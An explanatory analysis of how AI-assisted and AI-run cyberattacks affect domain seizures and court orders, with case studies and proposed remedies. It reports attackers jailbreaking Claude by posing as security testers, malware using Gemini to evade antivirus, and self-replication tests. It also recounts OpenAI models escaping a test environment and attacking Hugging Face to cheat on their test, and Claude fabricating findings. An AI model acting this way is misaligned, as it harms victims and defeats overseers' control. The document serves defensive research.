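One argument for faster seizure orders is that attackers now use AI to work faster. How much this matters depends on who controls the AI. A criminal can use a chatbot as a tool. A spy agency can give an AI system a target and let it carry out most of the break-in. In principle, an AI system could also run on servers it obtained itself and act for no one. Companies have documented plenty of AI-assisted crime and a growing number of AI-run break-ins, but nobody seems to have found an AI system that acts for no one.

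### EvilTokens

EvilTokens was a service for criminals who wanted to steal money through other people's email. It launched in February 2026 and sold access on Telegram for $1,500 plus $500 a month, according to *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026). It supplied ready-made phishing emails on 44 themes, which tricked people into approving a criminal's login. The criminal could then read the victim's email without a password, and changing the password did not always lock the criminal out.

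The AI helped most after the break-in. To divert a company's payments, a criminal has to find out who pays whom, who approves the payments and whose request nobody would question. Microsoft says that working this out from a stolen inbox used to take days or weeks, and that EvilTokens largely automated the work and cut it to minutes. Its chatbot translated and summarised emails, found invoices, identified the employees who could move money and suggested whom to impersonate. It could then draft the fraudulent message. The criminals still decided which frauds to attempt.

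Microsoft linked EvilTokens to more than 12,000 inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. The victims included property firms, banks and healthcare providers (Roberts, 2026, *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*). About 1,000 criminals used the service (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud*). The cryptocurrency company Coinbase traced about $1.1 million in payments to the operators. That is less than 1,000 joining fees would have brought in, so Coinbase probably saw only part of the money. The victims' losses are even less certain. Microsoft could match only 13 FBI complaints, reporting about $1.7 million in losses, and considers this a low estimate.

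Microsoft reported the operators to London's Metropolitan Police in August. Microsoft and Health-ISAC also sued in the Eastern District of Virginia. On 15 September, under the court's order, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled about 150 other domains (Kapko reports more than 175). Police arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, and later released them on bail.

Accounts differ on the date of the arrests. Kapko gives 18 September, which fits what the police told Greig. CircleID's *Microsoft Disrupts EvilTokens AI Cybercrime Service Linked to 12,000 Compromised Inboxes* cites Microsoft for 11 September. A seizure warns the operators, so if the later date is right, the two men had three days to destroy evidence.

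EvilTokens lasted about seven months, half as long as RaccoonO365. Its AI did not protect it from seizure, because the service still depended on ordinary websites and hosting companies. It also depended on AI models from several companies. One of them, OpenAI, helped with the takedown, and Microsoft has not named the others.

Such a service may not be hard to copy, because its developers had AI write much of the code. Cisco Talos, a security research team, found a criminal control panel called ARToken that shared infrastructure with EvilTokens. Microsoft's Steven Masada expects others to follow the same business model.

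### Other criminals who use AI as a tool

In May 2026, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working zero-day exploit, which is code that uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the code bypassed the second login step in a popular tool for managing computers. The criminals planned to use it on many targets at once, but their mistakes probably spoiled the attack, and the maker has since fixed the flaw.

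Technical skill is therefore a weaker sign of how dangerous an attacker is. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users stood out for how they organised AI to carry out an attack, rather than for their technical skill.

### Malware that consults a language model

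Some malware contacts a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, while running. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes this as a new phase of AI misuse, in which malware changes its behaviour partway through an attack. One program, PROMPTFLUX, prompts Google's Gemini model every hour to rewrite its code so that antivirus software won't recognise it, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Another, PROMPTSTEAL, gets its commands from a language model. The Russian group APT28, which Microsoft first called Strontium, has used PROMPTSTEAL in real attacks.

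Google described this kind of malware as "still nascent" in November 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Malware Now Actively Deployed, Says Google*. A third program on Google's list, PROMPTLOCK, was a prototype that New York University researchers built to study ransomware. By February 2026, Google had seen several malware families prompt Gemini for code for particular tasks, SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) reports.

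Rewriting malware's code makes it harder to detect, but does not make its command channel harder to seize. Malware that relies on Gemini for this may also give defenders another target, because Google can close the account it uses.

### Campaigns that AI runs for an owner

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them.

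In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and get in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. At its busiest, the system made several requests a second, more than a person could type. The group got past Claude's safety training partly by pretending to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

Only a handful of the break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. It needed no court order because the attackers were its customers. Outsiders have to rely heavily on Anthropic's account, since only Anthropic could see what Claude was doing.

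A year later, this way of working had spread to criminals and activists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The hacking cases included:

- A Russian-speaking espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic's evidence fits public reports about Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group.
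- Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of them copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.
- A lone activist who went after European political parties and related organisations, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.
- A Chinese-speaking group, including two university students, whose AI agents went on looking for software flaws while their owners were away.

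The Russian group's system is the most relevant to seizures. Its AI agents checked whether security products had started to detect its malware and, if so, changed and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected again. The group also automated choosing and registering domains, setting up the hosting for phishing emails, sending the emails and watching the command channels for new victims. The human operator mostly stepped in to improve the instructions.

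Anthropic describes these cases as its most notable, not as typical misuse. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. None of the attacks relied on a completely new technique. But none of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, so an attacker with better AI may be able to do more than these cases show.

Google has since found a system that needs even less supervision. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that it exploited software flaws without human input. The flaws already had fixes, so the system threatened organisations that had not installed them. Anthropic expects more attackers, from individuals to organised groups, to adopt such systems, some of which can already be downloaded for free.

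### AI agents that act for no one

An AI agent without an owner would have to do for itself what criminals now do for it. It would need a copy of its own weights (the files of numbers that make up a model), computers to run on, money to pay for them, and a way to keep running when people tried to shut it down.

Researchers have tested parts of this in the laboratory. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan and colleagues (2024) told two models with freely available weights to make a running copy of themselves. One succeeded in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. But their files were already on the machine, so the models did not have to steal anything, pay for anything or hide.

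Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute created a broader test, *RepliBench*. They divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights out of a secured system, starting up on new computers and staying there. They tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks.

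The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. Black and colleagues concluded that these models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly. The institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the success rate on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023.

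Success on separate tasks doesn't show that a model could complete them all in sequence. If an agent had to complete ten steps, each with a 60% chance of success and no second tries, it would finish all ten about 0.6% of the time. In practice, an agent can often retry, though a failed identity check or break-in may alert someone.

An ownerless agent could avoid renting computers by breaking into them. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, reports a test of this skill. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated company network, which its designers secured properly without deliberately planting a way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without help in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. Until April, no model had beaten even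 the institute's small, weakly defended network.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test also didn't measure whether they could keep control of servers while defenders tried to take them away. But $168 is little enough that an attacker could afford to try many networks.

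The closest thing to a real incident happened inside OpenAI. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models constantly test the containment. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI can act this quickly because it controls the computers. If a model were running on someone else's servers, OpenAI would have to ask the hosting companies to act, as Microsoft does.

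### Could an ownerless agent support itself?

The most detailed forecast of an ownerless AI comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Clymer, Wijk and Barnes considered what would happen if AI agents got hold of their own weights and tried to grow into a large population, and found no decisive barrier. The agents could use shell companies to get past basic identity checks, or buy ordinary gaming hardware. They could also spread across many hidden groups of computers. If they used known anonymity tools well, the authorities would probably not find most of these groups.

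METR gives business email scams, the kind of fraud that EvilTokens supported, as an example of how the agents might pay for all this. With 5% of that market, the agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. EvilTokens shows that AI can already do much of the skilled work, but it is weaker evidence that agents could earn that much. Its operators' traced income is a little over $1 million, although they sold the tools and left the scams to their customers.

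An ownerless agent would also have to compete with human criminals who use the same AI. Those criminals can open bank accounts, meet people and collect cash, while the agent would have to hire someone to do these things or trick them into it. Criminals already recruit "money mules" to move stolen funds, so this obstacle is probably not decisive.

### The abilities that matter for seizures

Many of the skills in these tests have little to do with seizures. An AI system that writes better phishing emails or finds a new flaw can do more damage before defenders act, but defenders can still seize the domains it uses. Three abilities affect what happens after a seizure.

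The first is rebuilding quickly. Human operators are already fast. Kimwolf and many of the booters came back within a day. AI could shorten this by detecting a lost domain immediately, at any hour, and setting up another. The Russian group had automated most of the necessary steps, but its agents rebuilt malware that antivirus products had flagged rather than replacing servers that a court had seized. Nobody seems to have measured how long an AI-run operation takes to recover from a seizure.

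A botnet's operator cannot use new servers to regain control of infected computers unless those computers can find them. Replacing servers quickly therefore mainly helps operators who still have a working way to direct infected computers to the new ones, such as a blockchain record, or who are looking for new victims.

Running many channels at once may therefore matter more than speed. Each spare channel takes work to set up and maintain, which limits how many a small criminal group can have. AI agents can do this work in parallel. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report used them to attack about 30 AI companies in four days, adapting the same method to each.

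Suppose defenders have a 95% chance of cutting any one channel in time, and the operator needs only one working channel. Defenders would cut every channel 77% of the time if there were five, 36% if there were 20, and 8% if there were 50. This assumes the channels are independent. If an AI system bought all 50 domains from one registrar with the same payment method, defenders could find them together.

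An attacker also needs accounts and hosting to rebuild. The criminal who attacked the AI companies had automated account creation too, with software that signed up at exchanges and marketplaces, passed their identity checks and stored the accounts for later. *RepliBench* found in 2025 that identity checks were one of AI models' main weaknesses, but in this case a person had built the system and the AI did not have to work it out alone. AI may add less here than in the other two areas, because criminals could already buy accounts from groups like Storm-1152 and rent computers from services like RedVDS.

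The attacker's AI also has to run somewhere. Anthropic can ban an account, but several of the attackers it studied used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid AI service. The activist's campaign ran on stolen keys for a month. Blocking a stolen key also cuts off the customer it belongs to, and the attacker can switch to another key. An attacker who runs a freely available model on hacked or rented computers doesn't need an account with an AI company.

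Defenders can use AI to work faster, as Microsoft did when it analysed Amadey and StealC. But faster analysis does not shorten the time a registry or hosting company takes to act on it.

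## Could these routes keep up with an adaptive AI adversary?

Whether defenders can keep up depends on how long each command channel works before somebody cuts it and how long the attacker takes to replace it. Nobody seems to have measured either delay for an AI-run operation, but a simple model can show when each one matters.

### Cutting time and rebuild time

Suppose a channel works for time D before defenders cut it, the attacker takes time R to rebuild it, and the cycle repeats. The channel is then up for a fraction D/(D + R) of the time. The figures in the table are illustrations, not forecasts.

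| Time until defenders cut it (D) | Time to rebuild it (R) | Share of time it is up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 day | 14% |
| 1 day | 10 minutes | 99% |
| 4 hours | 10 minutes | 96% |
| 100 seconds | 10 minutes | 14% |

Faster seizures work well against an attacker who needs about a day to rebuild, as many booter operators did. Cutting each channel after four hours instead of a day achieves almost nothing against an attacker who needs only ten minutes. To limit that attacker to a working channel 14% of the time, as four-hour seizures would for the slower one, defenders would have to act within 100 seconds, about 123 times a day. If they picked the wrong domain 1% of the time, they would take eight or nine innocent domains offline every week.

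Spare channels also help the attacker. Suppose defenders cut each channel after four hours and the attacker takes a day to rebuild it, so each channel is up 14% of the time. An attacker with five independent channels then has at least one up 54% of the time. To bring that down to 14%, defenders would have to cut each channel after about 45 minutes.

The model leaves out the attacker's costs, the chance of an arrest, whether infected computers can find a new channel, and any payment account or hosting company that links several channels. These omissions make the attacker look stronger than it is.

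But the model is too favorable to defenders in other ways. An attacker can prepare a replacement channel before losing the old one, which brings R close to zero. Time online is also a poor measure of harm. If infected computers check for instructions every hour, a channel that is up for one hour a day can still reach all of them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An attack in July 2026 was closer to the ownerless case than the incident that led OpenAI to pause training in September. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them cheat on the test.

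Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes thousands of actions spread over many short-lived virtual computers, and a command channel that moved itself between public online services. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that the agents gained administrator control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. A court monitor who can hold a hearing within 24 to 48 hours would have been too late to prevent that.

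Hugging Face dealt with the intrusion from its own side, without needing a court or a registry. It closed the holes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials.

Finding out whose AI it was took longer. Hugging Face went to the police without knowing. After Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI got in touch, unaware that its own models were responsible. OpenAI realized this only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

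In a larger attack, a delay like this could hold up the whole response. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. Suspending a domain is one of the few responses that can go ahead before anyone knows who is behind the attack, because the registry only needs evidence of what the domain does.

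### Who is the defendant?

An AI system cannot be a defendant under current law. It is property, so it owes no duties and cannot be liable, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain. A company that wants a civil order has to find a person or another company to sue.

There is usually a person or business behind the AI. EvilTokens had operators, and the espionage groups that used Claude had members who chose the targets. According to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, existing law may apply to a business that deploys an agent that causes harm. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

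Intent is harder to prove when an AI agent carries out the attack. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies mainly to people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, and the agent's owner may not have intended a break-in. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* warns that AI agents can produce results that nobody programmed or expected, making fault hard to assign. The legal scholars Gervais and Nay, whose work the law firm Jones Walker summarises, think this problem is overstated. Courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds.

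Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove intent or carelessness. Jordi Weinstock, a Harvard law lecturer, suggests animal law as a model in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). Under the traditional rule, someone who keeps a wolf pays for any harm it does, however careful they were, while a dog's owner usually pays only if they were careless or knew the dog was dangerous.

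California has avoided the problem of intent in another way, by suing over OpenAI's conduct rather than its models' intentions. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he wants court orders to stop these practices, any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

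Bonta sued four months after the attack. The case may change how OpenAI contains its models, but a suit of this kind is too slow to cut off a channel that an attacker is using now. It also depends on a developer that still controls the model, and a company that releases a freely available model can't switch off an attacker's copy. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that courts could still make a parent company strictly liable for an "orphan" AI. That liability might compensate the victims, but it would not stop the AI.

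### Can a court act without a defendant?

A John Doe complaint would probably still work at the start of a case. Federal rules let a company allege facts it expects to prove after further investigation, and Hugging Face could not have told in the first few days whether a person was directing the agents. A judge could therefore issue a temporary restraining order (TRO) much as judges do now.

If the investigation later finds nobody, the company has no one to notify and no one to win a default judgment against. Orders to registries would also be at risk, because the All Writs Act only lets a court issue orders in support of a case it already has the power to decide. No court seems to have ruled on this, but federal judges have to check their own jurisdiction even if nobody objects.

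A 1999 American law against cybersquatting, the abusive registration of other people's brand names as domains, lets a trademark owner sue the domain itself when the domain's owner is beyond the court's reach or impossible to find. The court can cancel the domain or transfer it. This would work against a fake Microsoft login page, but not against a rented server or a domain of random letters that resembles nobody's trademark. The government has a broader power to bring forfeiture suits against property used for crime.

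*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) would go further and treat some AI agents as legal persons, so that a court could seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. The paper describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If that agent causes harm, there may be nobody to hold responsible. The paper compares it to a ship, which a court can arrest and sell when its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies.

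The comparison with ships fails when the agent can copy itself. A ship is a single object and eventually has to enter a port. Arresting one copy of an AI agent leaves the others running, and the agent's money may be in a cryptocurrency wallet that no court can open. Leibo and colleagues' proposal is more promising for agents whose goals include staying in legal business and that would lose something by ignoring a court.

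The other routes depend much less on a defendant. Police warrants and Microsoft's copyright notices do not need one, and a registry or hosting company can enforce its own terms whether or not a person or company controls the account. An agent without an owner would have to invent a person to contest a copyright notice. An ownerless attacker would therefore weaken voluntary blocking least and probably weaken civil suits most.

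### Arrest and deterrence

Some booter owners gave up after the seizures because they feared prison. An AI agent with no owner has no such reason to stop. If an agent has an owner, police can arrest that person, but the agent may keep working until somebody finds and closes its accounts.

A criminal service run by AI would still have human customers, and probably human helpers to move its money, and these people can be deterred. Vu and colleagues describe a British campaign of Google advertisements that warned people searching for booters that attacks are illegal. The advertisements ran from December 2017 to June 2018 and cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise, but the effect disappeared soon after the campaign ended.

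Two papers suggest ways to deter the AI itself. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that strong defences would make an AI system that was planning to take control less certain of success. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving advanced AI systems some basic legal rights, such as the right to hold property and make contracts, so that they have something to lose from a conflict with humans. Both proposals concern systems with long-term goals, but *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) accepts that current systems may not yet have any lasting motivation to copy themselves. The threat of losing one domain would also do little to deter an attacker that can replace it in ten minutes.

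### The optimistic case

An AI attacker still needs most of what a human attacker needs. It needs domains or servers, as well as accounts, all of which others can take away. It also needs a way to pay, which may leave a trail. Microsoft reports that its work with police has contributed to the seizure of more than $35 million in cryptocurrency. An attacker that uses a commercial AI model also depends on the company that runs the model.

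An attack has to use several of these at once, so defenders can target the weakest. EvilTokens used AI throughout and still lost its websites. In the attack on Hugging Face, the command channel kept moving, but Hugging Face could shut the agents out without having to track the channel.

Defenders can also reduce D without waiting for new laws. Court monitors and copyright notices already let Microsoft act against new domains without filing a lawsuit for each one. Microsoft also uses AI models trained on domain impersonation techniques to find fake sites aimed at election candidates. If similar software flags a domain on the day an attacker registers it, defenders may be able to block it before he uses it.

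AI speeds up the investigation too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left a log of more than 17,000 events, including decoys. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to go through the log and reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. An attacker that takes thousands of actions in a weekend also leaves a lot of evidence, and a defender no longer needs a large team to read it all.

The benefit of faster analysis is limited, however, if courts and registries stay slow. Suppose defenders need one day to analyse a new domain and one day to get a hearing, and the registry then takes three days to act. If the attacker needs a day to rebuild, each channel is up 83% of the time. Cutting the analysis to one hour lowers this only to 80%. If all three steps took an hour each, it would fall to 11%. The optimistic case therefore depends on courts and registries getting faster, but almost all the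 evidence of AI's help so far is about analysis.

### The pessimistic case

Courts and volunteers work at human speed. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) complain in *Law at the Speed of AI* that legal processes resolve questions about AI agents slowly and after the event, if at all. The agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, and a registry with three business days to obey an order need not act on a weekend. The Conficker Working Group's members worked nights and weekends for months, but they could not have responded to a new channel every ten minutes.

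Defenders also could not block domain names in advance, as they did against Conficker and Necurs, if an AI system picked each new name only after losing the last. They might still find patterns in how the system registers domains, since copies of one model may make similar choices. But nobody seems to have tested this against an attacker trying to vary its behaviour.

The attacker may not need a registrar or a hosting company. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that plans a separate attack for each machine it targets (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). It spread through a network of Linux, Windows and smaller connected devices by exploiting weaknesses common in company networks. The worm runs its AI on computers it has taken over, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing, and no AI company can refuse its requests or close its account.

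A worm like this could make the command channel much less important. Ordinary malware depends on instructions from its operator, but a worm that contains its own AI can choose its next steps itself, so cutting it off from its author would not stop it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that once an agent starts to copy itself across other people's machines, there is "no single off switch". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an even more capable agent that would scatter copies over many data centres and steal money to fund its plans.

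But the worm was an experiment, and nobody seems to have found one like it in the wild. A cheap TV box probably can't run a capable AI model, so weaker devices would presumably have to get their instructions from stronger ones. Defenders can try to block the channel between them, which is much like the one in a peer-to-peer botnet. This limit may not last. Blycha and colleagues cite research that Anthropic published in October 2026 on whether AI models could copy themselves without access to a data centre.

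Restricting access to AI models is also a weaker control than the optimists suggest. When Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse the attack, their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face had to switch to GLM-5.2, which anyone, including an attacker, can download and run.

How well seizures work will therefore depend on what the attacker relies on. A criminal service like EvilTokens needs a shop that its customers can find, and AI does little to protect that shop from a court order. A botnet that uses a blockchain pointer and has AI agents to set up its servers would be much harder to keep offline, because infected computers could find each replacement server within minutes. A worm that carries its own AI and spreads across hijacked machines would leave little to seize,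 so stopping it would fall mainly to the owners of those machines, who would have to fix the weaknesses it exploits and clean up the infections.

### Proposed remedies

The main proposals would either reduce D or increase R. Each would also weaken a safeguard.

| Remedy | What it would change | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standing court orders | Lower D | Nobody independent checks each domain before the seizure |
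| Emergency procedures agreed among providers | Lower D, and several channels cut at once | Providers have less time to question a request |
| Customer checks for computing power | Higher R and fewer spare channels | Privacy, and access for people without the right papers |
| Incident groups among AI companies | Lower D for attackers who use commercial models | Customers' confidentiality |

The court monitors in Microsoft's cases apply a kind of standing order, but a person still has to approve each domain. To get D down to minutes, the court would have to let software apply the criteria and have the monitor check the results afterwards. An attacker who learned the criteria could then make innocent domains appear to match them. A court could limit the damage by letting the software suspend domains but not transfer them, and by ending each suspension after a day or two unless the monitor confirms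 it, though an innocent owner would still be offline until the suspension ended.

Providers could avoid going to court by making agreements among themselves. Gruetzemacher's framework for catastrophes includes two kinds of response. The first is circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices crash. Gruetzemacher recommends them for accidents, such as AI systems that interact too fast for people to intervene. The second is planned steps that somebody has to authorise. The framework relies on these against an AI system that is deliberately resisting control, because an intelligent opponent will adapt to any fixed response.

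The mildest of these steps are closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. Stronger steps cut off computing power or parts of the network, and the most extreme shut down the electricity supply. Only the mildest could be proportionate against an ordinary botnet, and they are also the easiest to agree on in advance. Registries and hosting companies could decide now what evidence they need, who may send it outside working hours, and how an owner can get a domain back. ICANN could help by granting waivers to many registries together, as Dennis Tan proposed.

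Gruetzemacher also insists that defenders remove the threat before they lift the containment, since otherwise it starts again. Conficker showed that removal can take years, so an emergency block meant to last days could last for years too.

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that AI developers prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a system, and that developers and governments coordinate across industries and borders. These measures would help most when the system is still running on computers that a developer or its partners control. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, calls for a kill switch, which would also help most in that case. OpenAI's halt order takes 35 seconds, which in the model would keep an attacker with a ten-minute rebuild time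 offline about 94% of the time.

Customer checks would require companies that rent out computing power to find out who their customers are. This would affect the rebuild time, R. If attackers take ten minutes to rebuild the channel and defenders take four hours to cut it, the channel is up 96% of the time. Raising the rebuild time to four hours lowers this to 50%. But some attackers would get past the checks, and others would use hacked computers. Every honest customer would also have to hand over personal details.

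Blycha and colleagues propose going beyond customer checks and registering the AI agents themselves. Each agent would be tied to a person or company that answers for it, and revoking its registration would end its authority to act. Criminals would not register their agents, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the system among its limits. Registration could still slow attackers down if websites and hosting companies refused to deal with unregistered agents, because attackers would then need to steal an identity or pose as a human. The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Congress, would take a small step in this direction by having a federal agency identify technical standards for proving an agent's identity.

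An incident group among AI companies would work like the trust groups that network operators already use. If one company saw agents attacking a target, it could ask the others to check whether the agents were theirs. OpenAI took four days to connect its models with an attack that Hugging Face had announced publicly. Sharing technical details of the attack in such a group might have cut that to hours, although OpenAI did not routinely monitor the system where it ran the test.

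Such a group would depend on companies being willing to report their own failures. Laws in California and New York require large AI companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI therefore did not have to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Companies might be more open with each other in private, but then outsiders could not check what they had agreed to keep quiet.

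The working group could also agree in advance which defenders may use commercial models to analyse attacks, so that safety filters do not block the next victim's analysis. It would have to vet them carefully, since attackers also pose as security staff, as the group that misused Claude in 2025 did. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack starts.
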